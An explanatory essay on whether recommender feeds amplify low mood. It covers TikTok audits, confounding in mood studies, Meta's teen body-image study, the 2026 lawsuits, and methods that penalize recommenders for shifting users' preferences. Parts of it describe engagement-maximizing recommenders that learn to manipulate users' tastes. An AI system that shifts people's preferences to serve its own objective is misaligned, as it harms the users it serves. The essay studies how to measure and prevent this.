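In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) studied emotion directly by giving simulated YouTube accounts emotional preferences and letting them choose videos accordingly. The title overstates what this method can show, because a script that prefers angry or sad videos has no emotions to reinforce. Such a test can only show that YouTube recommends more videos of that kind.

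### Controls, numbers and viewing rules

| Audit | Accounts | How they showed interest | Comparison | Matching share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, 2021 | Over 100 | Pausing or rewatching | Accounts with other interests | 93% in one account |
| Amnesty International, 2023 | 31 | Watching twice if the description had a listed term | Accounts with general or mixed interests | 40–55% at the US peak |
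| Baumann and colleagues, 2025 | 42 | Liking, rewatching and following | Accounts with the other interest, and the feed before the change | 52–67% over the run |
| Le and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | Liking | One account that only scrolled | Two to three times the control for sad mental-health videos |
| Amnesty International, 2025 | 12 | Replaying a researcher's viewing | Accounts that watched only harmless videos | 21% at most, including self-harm |
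| Jamie and colleagues, 2026 | 30 | 25 extra seconds of viewing | Avoidant and passive accounts | 45% over the week |

The UCLA audit has the cleanest comparison because its engaged and passive accounts made the same searches and differed only in how long they watched. Neutral accounts are hard to run because TikTok looks for bots. Baumann and colleagues planned to include some, but TikTok removed them.

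All the groups of accounts are small. In Amnesty International's 2023 test, five US accounts followed the same rule. Four had days on which more than 60% of videos were about mental health, while the fifth never reached 45%. With that much variation, five accounts per condition are enough to detect a difference between 45% and 18%, but not between 20% and 16%.

The exact percentages may not last either. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) concludes that such findings are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because several teams found the same direction in different years and countries, using different scripts.

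The teams took their viewing rules from lists of hashtags, a language model's judgement or a researcher's deliberate choices, not from measurements of people in a low mood. The engaged accounts at UCLA watched mental-health videos for about 32 seconds and other videos for about seven. In Kelly and Sharot's browsing studies, mood was only weakly associated with what people chose to read, so mood probably changes a real person's viewing by much less than the difference built into these scripts.

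### From dwelling to ranking, and no further

These audits establish one of the three links in a sad-content spiral. TikTok recommends more of a subject when an account spends longer viewing it, even without likes, follows or comments.

The UCLA audit measured how dwelling affects ranking, which is only one of the two effects that make up g, the strength of the feed's response to mood in the minimal model. The engaged rule raised the share of mental-health videos by 27 percentage points compared with the passive rule. If the share of sad videos would rise by the same amount, and a user watches like the passive accounts in her ordinary mood and like the engaged ones at her lowest, then g is about 0.27. With the model's invented values for recovery and for the effect of sad videos, the loop gain is 0.18, and the loop makes a small, lasting drop in mood 22% larger.

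If instead she already watches like the engaged accounts at a lowness of 0.3, g is 0.9 and the loop gain is 0.6, which makes the drop 2.5 times as large. The audit's results are compatible with both cases, and also with a g of zero, which would mean that mood has no effect on how long people watch. A script also cannot show whether the extra videos lower anyone's mood. A model of a user with interests but no mood would predict the same feeds.

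The audits also can't show whether lowering users' mood makes them use the app more. The UCLA scripts watched 40 videos a day whatever the feed contained, so the choice of videos couldn't have kept them on the app longer or brought them back sooner. The engaged accounts' feeds could look the same under a myopic recommender as under one that had learned user tampering.

As in the three-video example, the two would treat users who had shown no interest in sad videos differently. In Amnesty International's 2025 test, all three manually run accounts received a video about sadness or disillusionment within five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. But the recommender could have been exploring a new user's tastes as usual, and the test doesn't show that sad videos appeared more often than this would require.

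### Whether the feed stops at 45%

More than half of the recommendations to the engaged accounts at UCLA were still unrelated to mental health. About a third of the gaming bots' videos were also about other subjects, even though those bots sent much stronger signals. These results fit TikTok's statement that it mixes in other material, and they are evidence against a loop that always narrows a feed to one subject.

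The 45% figure is an average that includes the first day, before the engaged accounts' share had risen, so it isn't a ceiling. Jamie and colleagues report that the share levelled off after several days, but the share of sensitive content, a related measure in their appendix, was still rising when it reached about 42% on the seventh day. A week is too short to tell whether the share had stopped rising or was still rising slowly. Some earlier accounts also went well beyond 45%. In 2023, after 20 minutes of manual viewing, 72% of the videos that a Kenyan account received over the next 40 minutes were about mental-health struggles.

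The scripts' behaviour was also fixed, so a feed that responded fully to it would eventually settle. A person whose mood kept falling might linger longer and longer on mental-health videos, which could keep the feed changing. But the engaged accounts already spent extra time on every mental-health video they recognized and skipped the rest. A person could hardly send a much clearer signal through viewing time alone, although they could also like, save and search.

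Capping the share of sad videos would make a runaway loop less severe but not harmless. In the minimal model with g = 1.5, a 45% cap would reduce the user's resting lowness from 0.67 to 0.30, still more than four times the 0.067 she would have with a feed that ignored her mood.

The share of videos about mental health can also stay level while the videos become bleaker, and an audit that measures only that share would miss the change. In the hand-run French tests, the feeds were almost entirely about mental health within 20 minutes, but videos that expressed suicidal thoughts became more common over the following hours. The automated accounts in the same study showed a weaker response for videos about self-harm and suicide than for sad ones.

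## Telling mood decline caused by the feed from decline already under way

In an audit, researchers decide how long a scripted account lingers on sad videos. A real person lingers for her own reasons, some of which may also be lowering her mood. Someone whose relationship is ending may watch break-up videos and feel worse every week, but she might have felt just as bad with a feed of recipe videos.

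A causal diagram makes the problem easier to see. It has two paths that don't depend on the feed having any effect on mood:

trouble outside the app → low mood → sad viewing → sad feed

trouble outside the app → lower mood later

The question is whether a sad feed lowers a person's mood later. Even if it doesn't, people with sad feeds will tend to end up in lower moods than other people, because trouble already under way leads to both the sad feed and the low mood. Statisticians call that trouble a *confounder*. There is also *reverse causation*, because low mood produces a sad feed. Isolating the feed's effect requires knowing how the person's mood would have changed without the recommender's influence, which nobody can observe directly.

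In most research on media and mental health, reverse causation is only a problem to rule out, but a sad-content spiral requires mood to affect viewing as well as viewing to affect mood. Evidence that low mood leads to sad viewing therefore supports one part of the spiral. It is also a reason to distrust simple comparisons that seem to show that sad viewing lowers mood, because the viewers' mood may already have been low.

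### Two hundred users who were already declining

Suppose 1,000 people use a video app. 200 of them are about to fall by 10 points on a mood scale for reasons unrelated to the app, while the other 800 will stay the same. Of the 200, 80% have feeds heavy in sad videos, compared with 10% of the other 800. The feed has no effect on anyone's mood.

| | Already declining | Stable | Average fall in mood |
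|---|---|---|---|
| Sad-heavy feed | 160 | 80 | 6.7 points |
| Other feed | 40 | 720 | 0.5 points |

The two feed groups differ by about 6.1 points, even though the feed had no effect on mood. If a sad-heavy feed did lower mood by 1 point, the difference would be 7.1, and six-sevenths of it would still come from people whose mood was already declining. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

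A researcher who knew which 200 people were already declining could compare the feeds separately within that group and within the other 800, and the difference would disappear. In practice, the researcher has to ask. Suppose a fairly good question about recent mood correctly identifies 70% of the people who are declining and wrongly identifies 10% of the others. If the researcher compares the feeds separately among the people it identified and the people it didn't, then averages the results, the difference is still 4.4 points, so the question has removed less than a third of the false effect.

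### Why holding earlier mood constant can fail

The usual remedy is to compare people whose mood was the same when the study began. This works best if the study begins before the feed has affected anyone, which is hard to arrange with people who have used an app for years.

One problem with controlling for earlier mood is that it leaves out harm the feed has already done. In the minimal mood model with g = 1, the user's lowness settles at 0.20, three times what it would be with a feed that ignored her mood. If the study begins after that, her mood doesn't change during it, and an analysis of changes shows no effect. Even before her mood has settled, holding yesterday's mood constant captures only the effect of one day's videos. In that model, a wholly sad feed adds 0.2 to her lowness in a day, but 0.67 if it continues until her mood stops falling.

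The other problem is that the adjustment can make a harmful feed look helpful. Suppose half of 1,000 users have trouble at home and half have sad feeds, and the two are unrelated, so there are four groups of 250. By week 4, trouble and a sad feed have each lowered mood by 5 points. By week 8, trouble has lowered it by 10 points in total and a sad feed by 7.

| | Mood at week 4 | Mood at week 8 |
|---|---|---|
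| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Sad feed only | −5 | −7 |
| Trouble only | −5 | −10 |
| Both | −10 | −17 |

At week 8, people with sad feeds average −12 and the others average −5. This 7-point difference is the true effect. If a researcher compares only people whose mood was the same at week 4, the result is different. Nobody at 0 has a sad feed and everybody at −10 does, so only the two middle groups can be compared. In that comparison, the people with sad feeds average 3 points higher than the others.

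This happens because anyone who was at −5 without a sad feed must have had trouble at home, and that trouble kept lowering their mood. Mood at week 4 is a *collider*, a common effect of two causes. Holding it constant creates a correlation between the sad feed and trouble at home that wasn't there before.

So the researcher needs to adjust for earlier mood in the first example and must not do so in the second. Both problems occur together when a feed responds to mood and also affects it. Epidemiologists handle this with methods such as marginal structural models, which weight people by how likely their feed was, given their history. But the researcher still has to measure everything that influences both feed and mood. The methods also fail if people in a given mood nearly always get the same kind of feed, because then there is nobody to compare them with.

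### Changing the feed, or persuading people to change it

Randomized ranking avoids these problems because chance decides who gets which feed, so people with trouble at home are spread about equally across the groups. The experiments on Facebook, X and other platforms relied on this. Their conclusions still depend on the assumptions that one participant's feed didn't affect another's mood and that people didn't drop out because of how the feed made them feel. If the worst-affected users leave the study, the results will understate the harm.

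When researchers can't control the feed, they can ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to change it, for example by marking sad videos "Not Interested". Suppose 30% of those asked end up with a lighter feed, compared with 10% of the others, and average mood is 0.2 points better in the group that was asked. The estimated effect of a lighter feed is then 0.2 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 1 point. This is much the same arithmetic as in the sleep reminder study.

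That estimate applies only to people who changed their feed because someone asked. It also assumes that the request affected mood only through the feed, which is hard to guarantee. For example, a person who agrees to cut down on sad videos may also decide to call a friend.

Kelly and Sharot ran roughly the two halves of this design in separate studies. In one, 109 people chose pages from search results, and about half saw a label beside each result indicating whether the page tended to make people feel better or worse. Those who saw labels chose fewer "feel worse" pages, although the difference was barely statistically significant. This study didn't measure whether the labels improved mood. In the other, 200 new participants all saw the labels and reported a better mood after choosing more cheerful pages. Without an unlabelled group, this can't show that the labels helped, because people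 who were already cheering up may have picked the cheerful pages.

Kelly and Sharot's experiment with assigned pages is much firmer evidence, since it randomized what people read first. By the published figures, the assignment explained about 15% of the variation in later mood that remained after accounting for earlier mood, age and gender. But the negative pages were extreme, chosen from pages earlier participants had visited because they were 2.5 standard deviations more negative than average. The experiment therefore shows that very bleak text can lower mood for a few minutes, but not how a feed with somewhat more sad videos affects mood over a month.

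The effect of mood on browsing is harder to establish. In the same experiment, the group that the negative pages had put in a worse mood went on to browse more negative pages, and Kelly and Sharot treat this as causal evidence. The result supports an effect of mood, but the assigned pages could have influenced later browsing in some other way. The associations in their first two studies can't remove this doubt, because an argument that morning, for example, could have lowered someone's mood and also given her something unpleasant to look up.

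When a platform introduces a change at different times in different places, researchers can sometimes estimate its effect without a randomized experiment. Suppose a company introduces a new ranking in one country in March and in another in June. Between March and May, average mood falls by 0.5 points in the first country and 0.4 in the second, so the estimated effect is a fall of 0.1 points. This assumes that mood would have changed equally in both countries without the new ranking. The estimate would be unreliable if only one country had school exams in April, or if the company started with the country where users were already losing interest.

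Researchers can check whether mood in the two countries moved together before March. If it did, the assumption is more believable, though this doesn't prove that they would have kept moving together. The check requires mood surveys from before the change, so outside researchers would have to know the change was coming or happen to be running a survey already.

### Comparing a person with herself

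Another approach is to survey the same people repeatedly and check whether each person feels worse at times when their feed is sadder than usual for them. This rules out explanations that stay constant for each person, such as temperament or a lasting taste for sad films, but not those that change over time. If someone's father dies in March, for example, his death may both lower their mood and make their feed sadder that month.

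Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, applied this approach to screenshots from the phones of 145 adults. For up to a year, software captured the screen every five seconds while the phone was in use, producing about 111 million images. A neural network rated each image from negative to positive and from calm to exciting. The participants also answered questionnaires about depression and anxiety roughly every two weeks, 24 times on average.

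When the content on a person's screen was one standard deviation more negative than usual for them, their next depression score was 0.36 points higher on a 0-to-60 scale. The association was stronger when the content was also calm. This is relevant to a theory about sad videos, which are probably calmer than the insults and political quarrels in most of the feed experiments. Negative content was associated with anxiety only when it was also calm.

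People whose screens were more negative than other people's over the whole year were not detectably more depressed. This doesn't show that only short-term changes matter, because the estimate had a standard error of 2.3 points, more than six times the 0.36-point association. The study could easily have missed a substantial difference between people.

The word "predict" in the title needs care because the depression questionnaire asked about symptoms over the past week or two, which included many of the days the screenshots covered. The statistical model also didn't include a person's previous depression score. The result is just as consistent with someone beginning to decline first and then looking at gloomier things. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causality.

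The screenshots included email, messages and games as well as recommended content, so even a causal effect might have little to do with a feed. The neural network's ratings of negativity also agreed only modestly with people's ratings. Because it was trained on pictures, it may miss the meaning of text, such as the difference between a kind message and a cruel one that looks nearly the same.

The variation between people may matter more than the average. In the model, the individual associations had a standard deviation of 1.74 points, nearly five times the average. If these associations follow a bell curve, about one person in six had a link of 2.1 points or more between negative screen content and depression, while in roughly four in ten the link went the other way. This variation is consistent with a loop that could be strong in a minority. It would also occur if some people's troubles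 show up on their phones and other people's don't, regardless of how the content affects them.

Few people would agree to a year of screenshots. A less intrusive method is to ask them to donate their viewing history, which European law entitles them to request from a platform. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers asked 1,590 survey participants for their TikTok data. Of these, 430 signed up but 203 never came back, so at most 227 (14%) donated their data. The history gave a link to each video and when the user started it, so the researchers had to infer how long people watched.

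That survey was about addiction, but the same method would work with questions about mood. Viewing logs are much better than people's memories of what they watched. But they don't remove the confounding, and using them requires assuming that people who donate their logs are like those who don't. If low mood makes it harder to request a file, wait for it and upload it, the people of most interest will be the least likely to donate.

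### Symptoms first, scrolling afterwards

In *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) measured depressive symptoms in 479 adolescents, then asked them about social media every day for 100 days. Those with more symptoms at the start later reported more insecurity from scrolling (correlation 0.45) and slightly less fun (correlation −0.13). The 81 adolescents above the threshold for clinically significant symptoms reported about twice as much insecurity from scrolling as the others.

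Scrolling during those 100 days can't have caused symptoms measured beforehand. But earlier scrolling might have, and the symptoms and the later insecurity might both come from something else, such as bullying at school. Janssen and colleagues also didn't record which posts the adolescents saw, so their results could mean that depressed adolescents had bleaker feeds or that they reacted more strongly to ordinary ones.

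Symptoms were barely correlated with the amount of scrolling (r = 0.09), and the correlation was no longer significant after the researchers excluded the 2% of answers that looked untrustworthy. This is weak evidence against the idea that low mood keeps people on an app for longer, although mood could still affect which videos they linger on without changing their total scrolling time.

Total time on social media may be the wrong thing to measure. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* cites an eight-year study that found no evidence that it predicted changes in an individual adolescent's depression. As the paper's title indicates, increases in early adolescents' symptoms were predicted by how strongly they reacted to comparing themselves with people who seemed better off.

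### Meta's study of teenagers and body image

Meta, which owns Instagram, has records that outside researchers lack. *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (Reuters, October 2025) describes an internal study that combined some of those records with a survey. According to the full story, as printed in the Deccan Chronicle, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then reviewed samples of what those teenagers had seen over three months.

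Of the posts seen by the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% were "eating disorder adjacent", a category that included posts judging body types or prominently displaying parts of the body. For the others, the share was 3.3%. A wider set of troubling posts, including some that Meta classifies as "Suffering", made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the second did.

Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish which way the causation ran, since teenagers who already felt bad might be looking for such posts. Facebook, as the company was then called, had attached a similar warning to slides from earlier internal research, saying the method wasn't suited to evaluating causal claims. The caveat is right, even though companies have an interest in making it. In the UCLA audit, accounts that lingered on mental-health videos got two to four times as many of them as accounts that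 didn't, although none of the accounts had moods that could influence what they watched or be affected by it. A threefold difference in exposure can therefore arise without the posts affecting anyone.

In the survey, Meta asked about feelings *after using Instagram*, so it partly defined the vulnerable group by how its members reacted to what they saw. A teenager with more body-focused posts in her feed had more occasions to feel bad after using it, so the posts may have come first. The survey can't show how much of the difference arose this way and how much came from teenagers who disliked their bodies before they opened the app.

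Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, took it as support for the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She reasoned that much of what people see comes from the feed and not from searching. She may well be right, and that would fit what the audits found on TikTok. But her claim is about how viewing affects ranking, so it could be true whether or not the extra posts made the teenagers feel worse.

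Meta could in principle settle this by randomly reducing such posts for some teenagers, but it would first have to find the posts. Its existing screening tools, built to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the study's researchers had found by sorting their samples by hand.

### The same question in court

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression and anxiety. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the companies argued that her troubles had other causes. They pointed to medical records of abuse at home and said her therapist had never noted social media as a factor. Her lawyers relied on internal company documents, expert witnesses and her account of withdrawing from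 family and friends as her use grew. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

The jury had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor" in her decline, not whether they started it. That test could in principle cover a loop that only amplifies a problem, like the feed in the minimal model that triples the effect of a stressful job. But the verdict doesn't bear directly on sad content. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that jurors were instructed to disregard what the posts and videos contained, because US law shields platforms from liability for what users post. The case focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds.

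Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that all but one of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation could testify. Panish | Shea | Ravipudi LLP's *Plaintiffs Prevail in Key Expert Testimony Rulings in Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2025), an account from a firm on the winning side, lists longitudinal studies and Bradford Hill analyses among the methods she accepted. Bradford Hill analyses assess whether an association is causal using its strength, its consistency, the order of events and similar considerations. In the parallel federal litigation, the companies objected that such experts had failed to account for alternative explanations, but the court admitted much of the testimony. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) summarizes an article in which the firm's lawyers call this a mistake.

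Admitting testimony means only that a jury may hear it, and defendants can also offer their own explanations. In April 2026, Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes such as sexual assault, as the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reported. Meta appealed the March verdict in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

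## Penalizing the preference shifts a recommender induces

Studies of real users can usually detect a feed's influence only after the fact. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that engineers estimate a recommender's influence on users' preferences before releasing it, then train it to reduce that influence. They would use past records to model how preferences change, simulate users under the new recommender, and compare the simulated changes with ones that seem safe.

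### From logs to preferences

The method describes each item by a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences at step t by another list of the same length, u_t. The value to her of the item she chooses, x_t, is

r̂_t(u_t) = u_t · x_t

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose the numbers stand for cooking and sadness, and her preferences are (0.8, 0.6). A pure cooking video (1, 0) is then worth 0.8 to her, and a purely sad one (0, 1) is worth 0.6. Carroll and colleagues call this value "engagement", although a platform can't observe it directly, unlike clicks or watch time.

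At each step, the policy π uses her history to pick a slate, s_t, which is the selection of items she sees. A choice model then gives the probability that she picks each one:

P(x_t = x | s_t, u_t) ∝ P(s_t = x) × exp(β x · u_t)

Here P(s_t = x) is the share of the slate taken up by items of type x, and β measures how consistently a user picks what she prefers. If the slate is half cooking items and half sad ones, the user above picks cooking 55% of the time when β is 1 and 88% when β is 10.

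A platform's logs contain slates and choices but no preferences. So Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to turn a user's history into a probability distribution over her next preferences, and use the choice model to turn that into a prediction of her next choice:

P(x_{t+1} | s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = Σ_u P(x_{t+1} | s_{t+1}, u) × P(u | s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})

The subscript 0:t means everything from step 0 to step t, and the sum runs over all the preferences u she might have. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made. To predict well, the network has to learn how earlier slates affected later choices, so nobody needs to specify how preferences change.

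To test a new policy, the engineers start from a real user's history. The network estimates her preferences, the new policy picks a slate, and the simulation samples her choice from it and adds that choice to the history. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures for her.

The old feed may already have changed existing users, so Carroll and colleagues train another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and simulate forward from there. The network recovers only her preferences, so the simulation leaves out anything else about her initial state that affected what happened next.

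### What counts as a safe shift

Carroll and colleagues name two kinds of preference shift that they somewhat trust, rather than trying to define every bad one. They flag policies that shift users' preferences in very different ways, accepting that some of those policies may be harmless.

- **Initial preferences, u_0.** The user's preferences stay as they were. Carroll and colleagues call this standard very crude, since people change for good reasons too.
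- **Natural shifts, u_t^rnd.** These are the preferences she would have at step t if her recommendations were random. Ideally, the comparison would be with someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely. Random slates are a substitute that at least removes the recommender's control.

They measure the difference between the user's preferences under the policy and a safe standard as follows:

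D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[x_t^π · u_t^π − x_t^π · u_t^safe]

Here u_t^π is her preferences at step t under policy π, x_t^π is the item she picks under that policy, u_t^safe is her preferences by one of the safe standards, and E is the average over chance. D therefore measures how much more she values her picks than she would with the safe preferences. Suppose she starts at (1, 0), caring only about cooking, and ends up at (0, 1), picking sad videos. Each sad video is worth 1 to her now and 0 by her initial preferences, so each adds 1 to D.

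D doesn't behave like a distance, although Carroll and colleagues call it one. If the same user picked a video that was sad and about cooking in equal measure, it would have the same value under both sets of preferences, and D would be zero even though her taste had changed completely. D is negative when she would have valued her picks more with the safe preferences than she does now.

The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement:

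Σ_t E[r̂_t(u_t^π)] − ν₁ D(u^π, u_0) − ν₂ D(u^π, u^rnd)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties. Because each D contains the engagement term again, the objective simplifies, apart from a constant factor, to

Σ_t E[r̂_t(u_t^π) + ν₁′ r̂_t(u_0, π) + ν₂′ r̂_t(u_t^rnd, π)]

The expression r̂_t(u, π) is the value, judged by preferences u, of the item the user picks under policy π. Carroll and colleagues set both new weights to 1, which corresponds to ν₁ and ν₂ of one-third each. The recommender then maximizes the total value of the user's picks as judged by three sets of preferences: her current ones, her initial ones, and those she would have after random recommendations.

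Suppose her natural shift would take her from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). A policy that has turned her into a fan of sad videos scores 1 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.6 for each sad video she picks, while one that leaves her preferences alone scores 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8 for each cooking video. Both would score 1 on engagement alone.

### The simulated test

Nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented items and preferences as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if its direction matches the user's preferences, 0 if the two are at a right angle, and −1 if they are opposite.

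All users started near 130°. Their choices were more consistent in two regions, with β peaking at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. A recommender earns more reward from users who choose consistently. If half a slate is a perfect match and the other half is 60° away, the average value of a pick is 0.81 when β is 1 and 0.94 when β is 4. A recommender could therefore gain by moving users towards 270°.

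Carroll and colleagues adapted their rule for how simulated users' preferences change from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. The users leaned towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, and they expected more of whatever they had just seen most. After a slate with 60% of one type of content and 40% of another, they expected 77% of the first type.

The logs held 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each. Carroll and colleagues used 7,500 to train the network and 2,500 to check it. But they first trained and scored the recommenders on the true simulated users, so that errors in the network could not affect the result. These are the average totals over 1,000 trajectories:

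| Policy | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalized | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, unpenalized | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized RL gained the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences in one region. What users chose there had almost no value when judged by their initial preferences, and negative value when judged by the preferences they would have developed through natural shifts. Under random recommendations, their preferences would have drifted the other way, towards 80°. The unpenalized myopic policy pushed preferences in the same direction as RL, but less far.

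The penalty reduced the RL policy's engagement by about 30%, but engagement was still only about 8% lower than under the unpenalized myopic policy. A company that now uses a myopic recommender might therefore lose much less than 30% of its engagement by switching to penalized RL.

The penalized myopic policy did better than the unpenalized one on all three measures, including engagement. This is possible because a myopic policy doesn't maximize engagement over ten steps, so adding the penalty can happen to shift users toward preferences that produce more engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalized myopic policy's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so this result may not carry over to other settings.

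Penalized RL was trained on the same sum used to score it, so its high score is evidence that the training worked but not that users were better off. Better evidence comes from plots of the users' preferences, which stayed closer to both safe standards under penalized RL.

Under penalized RL, users' picks also scored higher by their initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), which makes D negative. Their tastes had probably changed while the feed kept recommending content that matched the old ones. A recommender that scores well by initial preferences may therefore be serving tastes that users no longer have.

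### When engineers have to estimate the users

A platform has no access to its users' true preferences, and testing an unsafe policy on those users could harm them. So Carroll and colleagues also trained RL policies entirely inside the learned model. They scored each policy on the actual simulated users, then with the learned model's estimates.

| Policy from the learned model | Scoring | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
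|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | True | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Unpenalized | Estimated | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Penalized | True | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| Penalized | Estimated | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked, and this time it reduced engagement by about 14%. The estimates also ranked the penalized policy well above the unpenalized one. But they greatly overrated the unpenalized policy, scoring it 1.48 by natural shifts when the true score was −1.83, so an engineer who checked only whether the score was above zero would have approved it.

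The estimates preserved the order between penalized and unpenalized policies, but they reversed the order of the two penalized RL policies, although Carroll and colleagues say the order was preserved. The policy trained in the learned model had a slightly higher estimated score (15.15 against 14.87), but the policy trained on the true users had a higher true score (16.05 against 15.52). A policy that trains inside a model can learn to exploit the model's errors, so the method looks better suited to finding large differences than small ones.

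### Knowing how people choose

The method requires engineers to know how preferences lead to choices. Suppose a user picks sad videos over cooking videos 80% of the time when a slate has equal numbers of each. In the choice model, this means β times the difference in value is about 1.39. Her choices alone don't show whether she has a strong preference and chooses inconsistently or has a mild preference and chooses consistently.

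When Carroll and colleagues gave the network moderately wrong values of β, its estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible. Larger errors in β worsened both these estimates and the network's predictions of users' choices. Engineers can observe those choices, so they could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts best, though this doesn't help when two explanations predict the same choices.

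People also differ in how they choose. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) compared 14 choice rules with the film ratings of 2,461 people over two years. With one common recommender, no rule was the best fit for more than 25.8% of people. That figure somewhat overstates the variety, because close variants of the top rule were best for another 28%. Most of the rules depended on an item's position in the list, so the study doesn't directly test the choice model that Carroll and colleagues used.

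*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a model that learns from data how random people's choices are, instead of assuming the form of that randomness in advance.

### Logs that contain enough variety

To predict the effect of a new policy, the network needs records of people responding to many kinds of feed. The simulated logs had plenty of this variety. In half the trajectories, the recommender chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed the full range of content 80% of the time, as the random baseline does.

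Real logs rarely contain anything similar. One exception is KuaiRand, a dataset from Kuaishou, which inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds (*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, 2026). But the users' viewing histories still come from the recommended feed, as *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out. The data can therefore show how someone responds to a random video, but not how her tastes would change after a month of random videos.

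Training a simulator on real logs doesn't guarantee realistic simulated users. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* reports that in a simulator built on KuaiRand, clicks varied little from one simulated user to another.

A preference model can also misclassify an existing taste as a new one when the recommender first detects it. For example, the sleep reminders in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* seem to have revealed existing tastes to the ranking system. A preference model trained on that platform's logs might count these as changes caused by the reminders, and so penalize the recommender for detecting what people already liked.

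### Random recommendations are still recommendations

A random feed also influences people. In the simulation, it drew users towards 80° because Carroll and colleagues had made that region attractive. On a real app, the effect of a random feed would depend on what creators upload, and creators probably make more of whatever the usual recommender promotes.

Unlike real users, the simulated users also had to pick something from every slate and could not leave. In Kalra's experiment on the Indian video app, people with random feeds used the app 35% less. Anyone who kept watching a random feed for months would be unusual, and a poor guide to how other people's tastes would develop.

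### What researchers have tried with real data

No published study seems to have carried out the whole method with real users. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to its estimation steps, using 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US Netflix users. Like the 2022 method, its model summarises each person's viewing history as a set of current preferences and uses a choice model to predict what she watches. It also gives recommended titles a bonus, which helps to separate how much people like a title from the effect of seeing it recommended.

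They estimated that random recommendations would reduce engagement, measured as the chance that someone watches anything on a given day, by 16%. They also checked the model against a randomized experiment in which Netflix made some kinds of title more prominent and others less, with eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of how viewing would move between titles, or away from Netflix, had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened.

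This is good evidence that a model trained on real logs can predict how people choose when recommendations change. But Zielnicki and colleagues didn't test whether it can predict how months of different recommendations would change people's tastes. They also didn't define a safe standard or penalize preference shifts.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) penalizes harm instead of preference change. Its recommender balances clicks against the consumption of harmful content, accounting for how recommendations alter users' interests. In a simulation that started from real film data, it outperformed other policies on both measures. This approach doesn't need a baseline for natural change, but someone has to decide which content is harmful.

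Language models might provide more varied simulated users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users saw only action and horror films, and tended to rate those genres higher after scrolling through more than 20 pages. This change resembles the known effect of repeated exposure on people. The result may only reflect what the language model learned about that effect from its training text, and the researchers say it needs more validation.

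### A cap instead of a penalty

A recommender can outweigh a penalty if changing the user brings in enough engagement. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a fixed limit instead. They measure influence at step t as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here θ_t is the user's preferences at step t, π is the new policy, π₀ is a baseline policy, and d measures the distance between the average preferences under the two policies. A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) over all steps stays within a budget B and no single Δ(t) exceeds a limit δ_max. If a policy moves a user 0.1 away from the baseline and keeps her there for 20 steps, it uses 2 units of the budget.

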